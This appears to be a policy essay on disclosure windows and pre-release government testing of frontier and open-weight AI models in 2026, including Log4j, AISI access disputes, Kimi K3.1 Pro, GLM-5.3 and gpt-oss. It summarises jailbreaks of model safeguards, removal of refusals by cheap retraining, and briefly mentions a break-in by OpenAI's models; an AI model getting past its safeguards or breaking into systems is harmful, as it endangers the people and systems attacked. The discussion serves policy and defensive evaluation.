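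Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team reported the flaw on 24 November 2021 to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j. The internet company Cloudflare later found signs of an attack on 1 December. According to Bloomberg, Chen warned Apache on 8 December that people in Chinese chat groups were already discussing the details, and urged it to hurry. Someone published a working exploit on 9 December, and Apache released its fix the next day. The fix was incomplete, so Apache released another within days.

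Nobody has established how the details got out. Someone who knew of Chen's report may have talked, or a stranger could have recognised the fix in the public code repository where Apache's developers had been working on it. Researchers had also described this general kind of attack on Java programs in 2016.

The industry ministry said it learned of the flaw on 9 December from other security organisations. Later that month, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba's cloud division for six months from a partnership for sharing information about threats. Alibaba said it had not realised at first how serious the flaw was, and promised to follow the rule more closely.

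It is debatable whether Alibaba broke the rule, because the 48-hour duty covers a company's own products and Log4j belonged to Apache. Chen had told Apache first, following coordinated disclosure practice. If Alibaba had also told the ministry within 48 hours, the Chinese government would have known about the flaw for two weeks before Apache released a fix. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated the episode in 2022, worried that the rule would give Beijing this kind of opportunity to exploit flaws before they were fixed. News of the Log4j flaw leaked before the ministry learned of it, so the early attacks are not evidence that the ministry misused a report. The penalty's main effect was probably to give other Chinese companies a clear reason to tell the ministry early.

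### Has the rule helped Chinese hackers?

*Sleight of Hand* (2023) found that the ministry's system passes reported flaws to organisations including part of the Ministry of State Security, the spy agency behind many Chinese hacking campaigns. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso wrote the paper for the Atlantic Council, a think tank. Their finding is good evidence that China's hackers could get the reports, but it doesn't show that they used them.

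Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* for 2022 found that China-based groups had increased their use of previously unknown flaws over the preceding year, and attributed this to the new rule. The rule may be the cause, but the timing alone is weak evidence, because those groups may have had more money or defenders may have got better at noticing their attacks.

Two cases from before the 2021 rule make the suspicion more reasonable. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future compared China's national flaw database, which the Ministry of State Security runs, with its American counterpart. The Chinese database usually published flaws sooner, but it was slower with some that Chinese hackers were using. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that an iPhone exploit shown at a Chinese hacking contest in November 2018 had been used against Uyghurs, a persecuted minority in China, before Apple patched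 it two months later. Both cases suggest that Chinese agencies use early knowledge of flaws when they have it.

### Europe's reporting duties

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws, but only those that attackers are already exploiting. Manufacturers must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of such a flaw, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The reports go through one shared platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

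This duty is much narrower than China's. At least one attacker already knows about the flaw, so keeping it from governments would protect fewer people, and governments can use the report to warn possible victims. But many other attackers will not know about it, and 24 hours is rarely enough time to write a patch.

More than 50 security experts objected to an early draft in an open letter in October 2023. They warned that dozens of government agencies would have access to a constantly updated list of unfixed flaws, which spies could misuse and thieves could steal. Intruders have broken into similar collections before. In 2015 Mozilla disclosed that an intruder had read 185 of its private bug reports. These included 53 severe flaws, ten of them still unfixed when the intruder saw them. Mozilla believed the intruder had used one of the flaws to attack Firefox users.

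The final law partly addresses the objection. The national team that first receives a report can delay passing it to other countries when sharing would be dangerous, and in exceptional cases ENISA gets only limited information. Fewer people can therefore see the most sensitive reports, but the platform will still be an attractive target.

### Which models did AISI miss?

The dispute over AI testing began when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch (summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). Comparable American organisations did get the model. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI still worked closely with developers, "including Anthropic",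 and had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its release (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the request was made because "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

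| Model | Released in 2026 | Did AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to approved partners | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly covered by the US request; not confirmed |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly covered by the US request; not confirmed |

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) is the source for the September releases in the last two rows. Neither company confirmed to Kelly that it had held them back, so Mythos 5.1 is the only model that AISI clearly missed.

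*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 because of the White House's request. The model came out more than three weeks before anyone reported the request, but if the policy really did cover every new model, it began before the news reports. Anthropic's announcement also fits this explanation, since it limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and said the company was working with the US government to add foreign partners.

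AISI's access to GPT-6 Astra is harder to reconcile with such a policy, unless American agencies finished early enough to leave AISI some time. OpenAI said AISI had limited time with Astra, but did not say why.

### Why test at home first?

The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. That is a reasonable argument for delaying foreign companies that might use a model to look for flaws, since the delay would give American defenders a head start. It is a much weaker argument for delaying AISI, which measures what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. AISI would endanger American systems only if it misused its access or let someone else in.

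Theft of the model itself is a more serious danger, but delaying AISI's access would do little to prevent it. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If Irving is right, the weak point is the companies' own computers. A tester that sends requests to those computers never holds the weights, so excluding it would not make them harder to steal.

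The delay also has a downside for Americans. AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, for example, gave OpenAI a chance to strengthen its safeguards before the public launch. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI, and called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent". The two institutes can also work together, as they did in July when they assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3.

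British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described a fear that only Washington would review frontier models. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued instead that an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory.

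Newton-Rex is right that AISI has little power over a company that refuses. But a British law would not have easily settled this dispute, because Anthropic would have faced both a legal duty in Britain and a request from the US government. It might have kept the model out of Britain.

The EU was also waiting for access. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but it still did not have Mythos 5.1, which had been out for more than a week. A government that gets each model one version late can learn a good deal about it but cannot affect its release.

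### The reversal in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. According to Butcher, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for the reversal, and AISI would again get unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the report (The Straits Times).

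AISI's later work suggests that it has good access again. On 1 December it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI built the network like a well-secured real one and, unlike in other simulations of this kind, did not plant a route for the attacker to find. Both Astra models compromised it. OpenAI must have cooperated, because AISI tested versions with the hacking safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot get. But AISI did not say whether it had GPT-6.2 Astra before the public did, so the test does not prove that early access has resumed.

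The reversal also leaves AISI dependent on a decision that Washington could change again. The White House had made its request privately, and the public learned about it from reporters. British officials have no published promise to rely on for the next model.

### The NSA's double role

The US government's own review has a conflict of interest too. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and judges which models meet it, so no outside experts can catch a mistake. The public would not know if the threshold were so high that a dangerous model could skip the review, or so low that developers were asked to submit models that posed little risk.

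The NSA has a further interest in the outcome because it both protects American systems and hacks foreign ones. A low threshold would give it more models before trusted partners get them. A model capable enough to be covered would also be good at finding flaws that the NSA could use. Even an honest evaluator has to find such flaws to measure the model's ability, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the agency was testing a model or using it.

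Any new flaws the NSA found this way should go through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where other departments can outvote it. Those departments have no vote on whether a model meets the threshold. Giving that decision to a board like the one that reviews flaws would be a simple improvement, because it would include departments that have no use for hacking tools.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using research centres as checkers. These centres are independent of AI developers, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. They would therefore be better at catching technical errors than at resisting pressure from the NSA.

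Few other agencies know as much about hacking as the NSA. That is a good reason for it to design the tests but a weaker reason to let it judge the results alone, especially as intelligence agencies were central to the plan from early on. Before Trump signed the order, the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI on a draft that would let intelligence and other agencies review advanced models, according to Schwartz and Palazzolo, in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release*.

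A government that is told first can also gain control over who gets access next. In July CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which organisations could join Anthropic's and OpenAI's early-access programmes, a choice the companies had previously made themselves (The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disagreed.

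### What if every government wants to go first?

Other governments could copy the American argument. Google DeepMind has an American parent company but is headquartered in London, so Britain could ask it to hold models back from CAISI until AISI had finished testing them. The EU could try to make early testing a condition of selling a model in Europe.

Suppose three governments each want 30 days with a model. The reviews take 90 days if the governments test one after another, and 30 if they test at the same time. The table also shows the chance that no rival releases a comparable model before the reviews end, again assuming that one arrives at random every 30 days on average. The last column shows the total days of access across the three governments, assuming that each keeps the model until all have finished.

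| Arrangement | Total days | Chance that no rival arrives | Days of government access |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three at once | 30 | 37% | 90 |
| Starting a week apart | 44 | 23% | 111 |
| One after another, 30 days each | 90 | 5% | 180 |
| One after another, 10 days each | 30 | 37% | 60 |

In a 90-day sequence, the third government would start its review after day 60. By then there is an 86% chance that a rival has released a comparable model, so a further delay would probably do little to keep the capability from attackers. The developer would also be losing customers to the rival, and would probably press to shorten or skip the last review.

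Testing in sequence doesn't make a leak less likely either. If the risk grows with each day that a government has access, a 90-day sequence carries about twice the risk of three simultaneous 30-day reviews, because the first government keeps the model for 90 days and the second for 60. The developer could make the two risks about equal by ending each government's access after its 30 days.

Giving each government ten days keeps the total at 30 but leaves little time to follow up a surprising result. One advantage over simultaneous testing is that the second government can check whether the developer has fixed what the first one found. Governments that test together can get much the same benefit if the developer sends them all an updated version halfway through.

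Simultaneous tests would put more strain on the developer, whose engineers would have to help three teams at once. The teams might also run many of the same tests. They could reduce both problems by agreeing on a shared set of basic tests and dividing up the rest, though intelligence agencies may not want to reveal what they are looking for.

Security embargoes offer a precedent for telling everyone at the same time. A report to linux-distros reaches all 20 member organisations at once, and none of them can ask the others to wait while it protects its own users. A government that insists on some priority could take a short head start instead of completing a full review before the others begin. If American agencies got a model five days early and everyone then had 30 days, the reviews would take 35 days in total.

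## What can a window do for a model whose weights will be published?

Governments can argue over who tests a model first only if its developer is willing to delay release. The developer of an open-weight model has the most reason to wait, because it can't withdraw the weights once they are published. But it often has no duty to wait, and waiting protects few people if another company publishes an equally capable model straight away. In 2026 two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Moonshot, each announced a model about two weeks before publishing its weights. Two weeks is long enough for outsiders to test a model and for a few defenders to use it, but the delay probably did little to make the published copies safer.

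### A release that nobody can undo

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the ability to monitor users or withdraw the model, as AISI points out. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often train the refusals away. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost of removing the safeguards from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of computing.

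Early testing is worth more for an open-weight model because the developer cannot fix the copies people already have. Suppose a test before release finds a weakness that would otherwise come to light ten days after release. The developer of a closed model could fix it then, so the early test prevents ten days of misuse. If attackers would have used an open-weight model for 120 days, an early test that leads the developer to hold it back prevents 12 times as much misuse. But if a rival publishes an equally capable open model on day 15, attackers can switch to that one, and the early test prevents only 15 days of misuse.

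People are already misusing open models. The House committee says attackers breached several large South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026, reportedly with an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If the attackers ran their own copy of the model, DeepSeek could not have cut off their access.

Most people use a published model through a company that hosts it, because the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. Kimi K3's files alone take up 1.5 terabytes. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot's licence for K3 requires companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million a year to negotiate a separate agreement. This is a commercial term, but Moonshot could use such agreements to make the largest hosts monitor their customers. The agreements would not stop a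 criminal who rents computers and ignores the licence.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro's 12 days

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on its hosted service on 23 October 2026, promised the weights by 4 November, and published them on that date. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training.

That extra training also made the model better at hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding. For the open release, the company removed the security content from both stages and kept ordinary programming tasks.

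Moonshot then compared builds with and without the removal on a private test. Each task concerned a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code chosen by the attacker. It had three attempts, with the software's usual protections switched on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other open models.

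| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

At face value, removing the data undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and even that may overstate the effect. All four scores match a 21-task test on which the models solved 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks. Moonshot's test may be larger, but if it had 21 tasks, the model solved only two fewer after the removal, which could easily be chance. The remaining improvement over Kimi K3 would be ten tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

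Moonshot aimed to avoid publishing weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability, not to make the model harmless. It said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The table gives this some support, because the unfiltered build would have beaten DeepSeek's open model and the released one did not. If there were 21 tasks, though, each gap was only one task.

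The comparison with closed models is less reassuring, because safeguards may have kept attackers from using those models' full abilities. An open model can therefore stay behind the frontier and still give attackers abilities they couldn't use before. If every open-weight developer follows Moonshot's principle, the abilities available without safeguards will keep rising, though they will stay behind those of the best closed models.

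No outside evaluator seems to have published a test of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability during the 12 days. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) noted a day after the launch that Moonshot's results had no independent confirmation. Maier thought nobody could check them until the weights came out. Outsiders couldn't check the comparison between the two builds, since they never had the unfiltered one, but they could have sent hacking tasks to the hosted model, as the British and American institutes had done with Kimi K3 in July. A month after publication, NIST's list of AI evaluations had no entry for K3.1 Pro.

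The most important unknown is whether someone could train the removed skills back in. Moonshot measured the model as released, but an attacker with the weights can collect security material and continue the training. Removing the skills is a useful safeguard if restoring them takes months of expensive work, and one of the few that remain after publication, but it is only a minor inconvenience if a little training is enough. A 12-day window would be long enough to start measuring this, but only for a tester who has the weights or can retrain the model on Moonshot's computers.

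### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI faced the same problem in 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release to allow more safety tests, noting that the company could not withdraw the weights once they were published. OpenAI published them on 5 August.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to do what a capable attacker would do. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests and then to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. For biology, they used tasks related to creating a biological threat and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they had it practise on break-in exercises like those AISI uses.

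Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level OpenAI calls "High" in both areas. gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biology capabilities available from open models, but it did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI counted these results in favour of publication. Like Moonshot, OpenAI judged its model partly by what people could already get, but it tested the model after hostile retraining.

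OpenAI did the retraining itself and used outsiders mainly to check its method. METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang read a draft, received unpublished details and questioned the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. This is a good use of a short window, because reviewing a method takes far less time than repeating the training. But although the reviewers could improve the experiment, they couldn't confirm its result, and OpenAI decided which advice to take.

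Later measurements of the ordinary model fit OpenAI's conclusion. CAISI reported in December 2025 that gpt-oss solved 49.5% of the hacking exercises in the Cybench benchmark, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. CAISI also found that people had downloaded gpt-oss more than 20 times as often in its first month as they later downloaded Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, so a mistake would have reached a great many people.

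A worst-case test can also become outdated as training methods improve. Moonshot raised its exploit score from 33.3% to 81% on the same base model. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2, and its model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that it more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks. Both companies have skilled staff and a lot of computing power, so a criminal group could not easily repeat what they did, though a state might.

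### GLM-5.3's two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

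Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 describes the model's hacking ability as "emergent" and faster to develop than expected. That account is only partly convincing, since Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws. The company may have expected an improvement, but not such a large one.

Z.ai's safeguards included request screening, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen. Screening and monitoring protect a hosted service, but someone running a private copy can leave them out. The training comes with the weights, but Anthropic's researchers later got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most attempts with simple techniques. Two more weeks of work on refusals would probably not have changed much, because attackers can also remove refusals by retraining the model.

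Z.ai reported that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws in software including the Linux kernel, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Two weeks gave volunteers little time to repair such flaws, but a partner such as a security company could use that time to update its own products.

A longer delay would hurt companies like Z.ai. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese developers have too few chips to serve many users while also training their next models. Publishing the weights lets other companies supply the computing power. OpenAI can earn money from a model without publishing its weights, but a developer short of chips may lose most of its audience while it waits to publish.

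Z.ai gave partners early access, Moonshot published a comparison with and without the risky data, and OpenAI tested the worst case by retraining its model as an attacker would. Neither Z.ai nor Moonshot seems to have published a test like OpenAI's. No law required any of these steps. Doing all three would take an open-weight developer only a few extra weeks if it started before training ended.

### CAISI's tests after release

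Chinese developers have no agreements with CAISI like those the American companies signed. CAISI evaluates their models once it can get them, usually after the weights are public. It published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, eight months after the company's R1 model attracted worldwide attention. CAISI has become much faster since then.

| Model | Release | CAISI's results | Delay |
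|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 30 days at most |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 22 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026; weights due by 27 July | 23 July 2026, with AISI | 7 days; 4 days before the weights were due |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026; weights two weeks later | 17 September 2026 | 34 days; about 20 after the weights |
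| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026; weights on 4 November | None by early December | – |

Kimi K3 is the only one of these models whose test results came out before its weights were due. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 never managed to run code of its choosing, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. If K3 had done as well as the strongest models, Moonshot would have had four days to reconsider publishing the weights, though neither government could have forced it to.

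Because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, the institutes could use only some of their hacking tests, and their overall estimate of its ability was less certain than those for other models. Once the weights are public, an evaluator no longer needs the developer's help. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented computers and set its own limits on how long the model could work. CAISI could also take as long as it needed, and retrain a published model to see how dangerous the model might become.

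Independent tests are valuable even when they come late. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro was about level with two-month-old American models, but CAISI, which used some private tests, found it level with an eight-month-old one. DeepSeek had an obvious reason to choose flattering benchmarks. Moonshot had the opposite incentive on its exploit test, since a low score would make the release look more responsible, so an outside check of the 81% matters just as much.

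A report published three weeks after a model's weights can still show defenders what attackers now have. For example, CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which gave companies a familiar model to test their defences against. On 30 October, about two months after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Japan's AI safety institute published its own tests of how well that model writes exploits, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). By then the results could help people prepare for attacks and perhaps influence Z.ai's next release, but they could not affect the release of GLM-5.3.

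### Should the American review cover open models?

The White House framework reportedly covers only closed models, and Axios reported that it states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Supporters of open development have good reasons to want this. Organisations can run an open model privately, adapt it to their work and rely on it not to change, as AISI acknowledges, and some safety research is impossible without the weights. Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, used one, GLM-5.2, to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models after safeguards on American models had stopped those models from helping.

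The other argument for leaving open models out is practical. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", Alibaba's family of open models. The framework offers American companies a way to stay on good terms with their government, which matters little to a company in Beijing. Hoefer saw restrictions on the use of Chinese models as a separate dispute that was still being negotiated.

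Critics fear that the exclusion will favour Chinese companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution noted that many of the best open models are Chinese, and thought the administration seemed more worried about a few closed American companies dominating AI than about Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the framework could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost".

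Excluding open models from review leaves the burden on closed models alone, but the effect has probably been modest so far, because the review is voluntary and open models have usually been months behind. Reviewing closed models first also makes some sense, because they tend to reach dangerous abilities before open models do. The government can learn from tests of closed models what open models will be able to do some months later.

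But the US government's inability to bind Chinese developers does not explain why the framework leaves out American developers that publish weights. A voluntary review binds no one, and a developer about to publish weights has more to gain from it than a developer that can withdraw its model. The government could offer the review without restricting what the developer publishes. At least some developers would probably accept, since OpenAI used outside reviewers for gpt-oss without a government programme.

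Officials have considered other ways to deal with Chinese models, according to Axios, including making American companies that host them guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches, and putting more developers on the Entity List, which restricts trade with foreign companies. Z.ai is already on that list, the House committee noted, and it still published GLM-5.3. Rules for American hosts could protect their customers from an insecure model, but would do little about an attacker abroad who downloads the same weights.

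### Will China check models before release?

The Chinese government could impose a window on Chinese companies, which Washington cannot do. Webster thinks Beijing certainly has the power to stop them from publishing weights, by legal or other means, so it evidently did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. China also gains a good deal from open releases, which spread its technology abroad, attract investment and talent, and put pressure on American companies' prices.

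In a speech on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", but he also asked for security, controllability and better measures against loss of control. Webster says that some people misread the speech as a firm commitment to open models. Chinese policymakers have long demanded both development and security without settling which comes first.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a clampdown, because the state already watches the platforms they would have to organise on. A rise in hacking that harms Chinese interests seems more likely to cause one. K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 have increased that danger since officials allowed the earlier releases, because a Chinese bank's software is no safer from a published model than a South Korean bank's.

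In October the government moved in that direction with draft export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws, AsiaOne reported. The draft was open for public comment, and it is unclear whether publishing a general-purpose model's weights would count as exporting such a tool. If it did, a developer might need official approval before publishing. The House committee also cited reports that Beijing had considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Anyone can copy published weights across a border, so enforcing such a limit would effectively mean keeping those models' weights unpublished.

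A Chinese review could delay attackers' access to an unrestricted model, which would help defenders everywhere. But officials in Beijing would have no duty to share their results, and they would have the same conflict of interest as the NSA. They might also approve a model that threatens mainly foreign systems. Defenders outside China would have more time before publication, but might still know nothing about the model until they could download it.

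## What rules would keep testing useful when several developers are level?

When several developers are level, a rule works best if it makes all of them wait equally long, which leaves their order unchanged. A developer that waits 30 days by itself gives its rivals 30 days of sales. The rule must also allow for developers it cannot bind, such as a foreign company that publishes its model's weights. The best rule is probably a short minimum testing period for everyone, with any further delay ending once attackers can get the same ability elsewhere.

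### What does waiting cost?

Suppose developers A and B each have an equally capable new model ready, and can release it today or hold it for 30 days. Customers bring in $12 million of profit a day, split equally among the developers that have released. Each day that attackers can't get the new ability saves each developer $7 million in lawsuits and lost trust. Each day of testing improves a developer's safeguards, which is worth $1 million to it. These sums are illustrative, and the example exaggerates the cost of waiting by counting postponed sales as lost. The table gives each developer's result over the 30 days, in millions of dollars.

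| | B waits | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 240, B 240 | A 30, B 360 |
| A releases at once | A 360, B 30 | A 180, B 180 |

Developers A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by releasing at once, whatever B does. It gets $360 million instead of $240 million if B waits, and $180 million instead of $30 million if B doesn't. B faces the same choice, so both release at once, and each ends up $60 million worse off than if both had waited.

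A fine for early release can change the outcome. With a fine above $120 million, each developer prefers to wait if it expects the other to wait. Above $150 million, each prefers to wait even if the other releases early.

A and B might also keep an agreement to wait without a law, because they will face the same choice with their next models. A developer that breaks the agreement gains $120 million once, then loses $60 million in each later round if the other stops waiting too. Breaking it therefore doesn't pay if both expect more than two further rounds. But each needs to know whether the other waited, which is hard because outsiders rarely know when a model was ready.

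Developers sometimes accept such costs alone. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", according to Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in an essay quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. These are good signs that the companies care about more than immediate sales. But Amodei describes Anthropic's steps as experiments, and a company can end an experiment when a rival pulls ahead.

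Suppose a third developer, C, is not bound by the rule and releases an equally capable model after ten days, without effective safeguards. From then on, attackers have the ability, and C takes a share of the sales. This table shows what A and B each get, in millions of dollars.

| What A and B do | Sales | Attackers kept waiting | Testing of safeguards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 140 | 0 | 0 | 140 |
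| Wait all 30 days | 0 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Wait until C releases | 80 | 70 | 10 | 160 |

A rigid 30-day rule now leaves A and B worse off than no rule, so they have good reason to lobby against it. With these numbers, the rigid rule makes them better off only if C takes more than 18 days to release its model. If the wait ends when C releases, A and B are better off than if they had released at once, but they lose 20 days of testing their safeguards. Losing that time has little effect on A and B in this example, but it could seriously affect the people their models might harm.

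### When should a window end early?

Embargoes have long had rules for this situation. The parties fix the publication date in advance, so no vendor gains by stalling, and they publish earlier if attackers start using the flaw or news of it leaks, as happened with Meltdown and Spectre. The Linux kernel developers threaten to shut out anyone who breaks an embargo, and a similar threat could keep A and B cooperating.

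AI developers should copy the early ending only in part. Ending an embargo gives users the information they need to protect themselves, but ending a testing window releases another powerful model, which may have a weakness that the rival's model lacks. A rival's release should therefore end only the part of the wait that it has made pointless. If attackers can already use C's model for hacking, delaying A's model because of its hacking skills protects few people. A should still complete a minimum period of safeguard testing. Meanwhile, it should give the model to more defenders, who now face attackers with an equally good tool.

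Developer A benefits if C's model is judged comparable, so an outside tester should make that decision, using the same tests on both models. General scores can mislead. Kimi K3 had a high general score, but ending a hacking-related window because of it would have been a mistake. The British and American institutes published their assessment of that model after a week, a delay that is tolerable in a 30-day window but takes up half of a 14-day one. The tester should also check the safeguards on C's model, because a well-protected model gives attackers much less than an unprotected one.

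A developer can write a similar exception into its own safety policy, promising to hold back a dangerous model unless a competitor has already released one like it. OpenAI and Moonshot reasoned roughly this way when they judged their open-weight models partly by what people could already get. The exception makes sense when the dangerous ability really is available elsewhere, because delaying the release then loses the developer sales and protects almost nobody.

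The argument against these clauses is that they invite a race to shorten testing. Suppose three developers plan windows of 30, 20 and 10 days, and each one's policy lets it match the shortest. The first two cut to 10 days, so the third loses its advantage and has a reason to cut to five, and the others can follow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that commercial incentives could drive this kind of race to the bottom.

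Three limits would remove much of the danger. A developer could use the clause only after the rival's model was on the market and an outside tester had confirmed the comparison. The clause could shorten a delay but never excuse weaker safeguards, because a second badly protected model would give attackers another chance.

### Which kinds of testing still work at parity?

A window just before release is only one way to organise testing. The table compares seven designs by whether each mainly checks the model, gives defenders a head start, or keeps a capability from attackers.

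| Design | Main purpose | Effect of having a level rival |
|---|---|---|
| Short fixed window | Checking the model | Results stay valid; the wait costs less than a long one |
| Access from training onward | Checking the model | Little effect |
| Evaluators inside developers | Checking the model | More useful, because they can confirm that rivals waited |
| Testing before internal use | Checking the model | Results stay valid, but developers are more tempted to hurry |
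| Joint window with shared findings | All three | Works only if every level developer joins |
| Testing after release | Checking the model | More useful, because it shows what attackers have |
| Hardening systems now | Defenders' head start | Little effect; rivals supply more tools |

A fixed window of 14 days is long enough to run most automated tests and investigate some unexpected results. In the example, a developer that waits alone gives up $70 million over 14 days and $150 million over 30 days. The important change would be to make the 14 days a minimum, because the American order sets only a maximum.

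If evaluators had access from training onward, they could test successive snapshots of a model and prepare for the final one. They could start slow work, such as studies with human participants, months before release. They would still need a short final check, because a late change can matter, as it did with Mythos Preview. The main drawback is that longer access leaves more time for a leak.

Evaluators inside a developer could see its safety practices as well as its models. Amodei wants the law to give them "roughly employee-like access", according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and that a White House accord has encouraged the rest of the industry to take similar steps.

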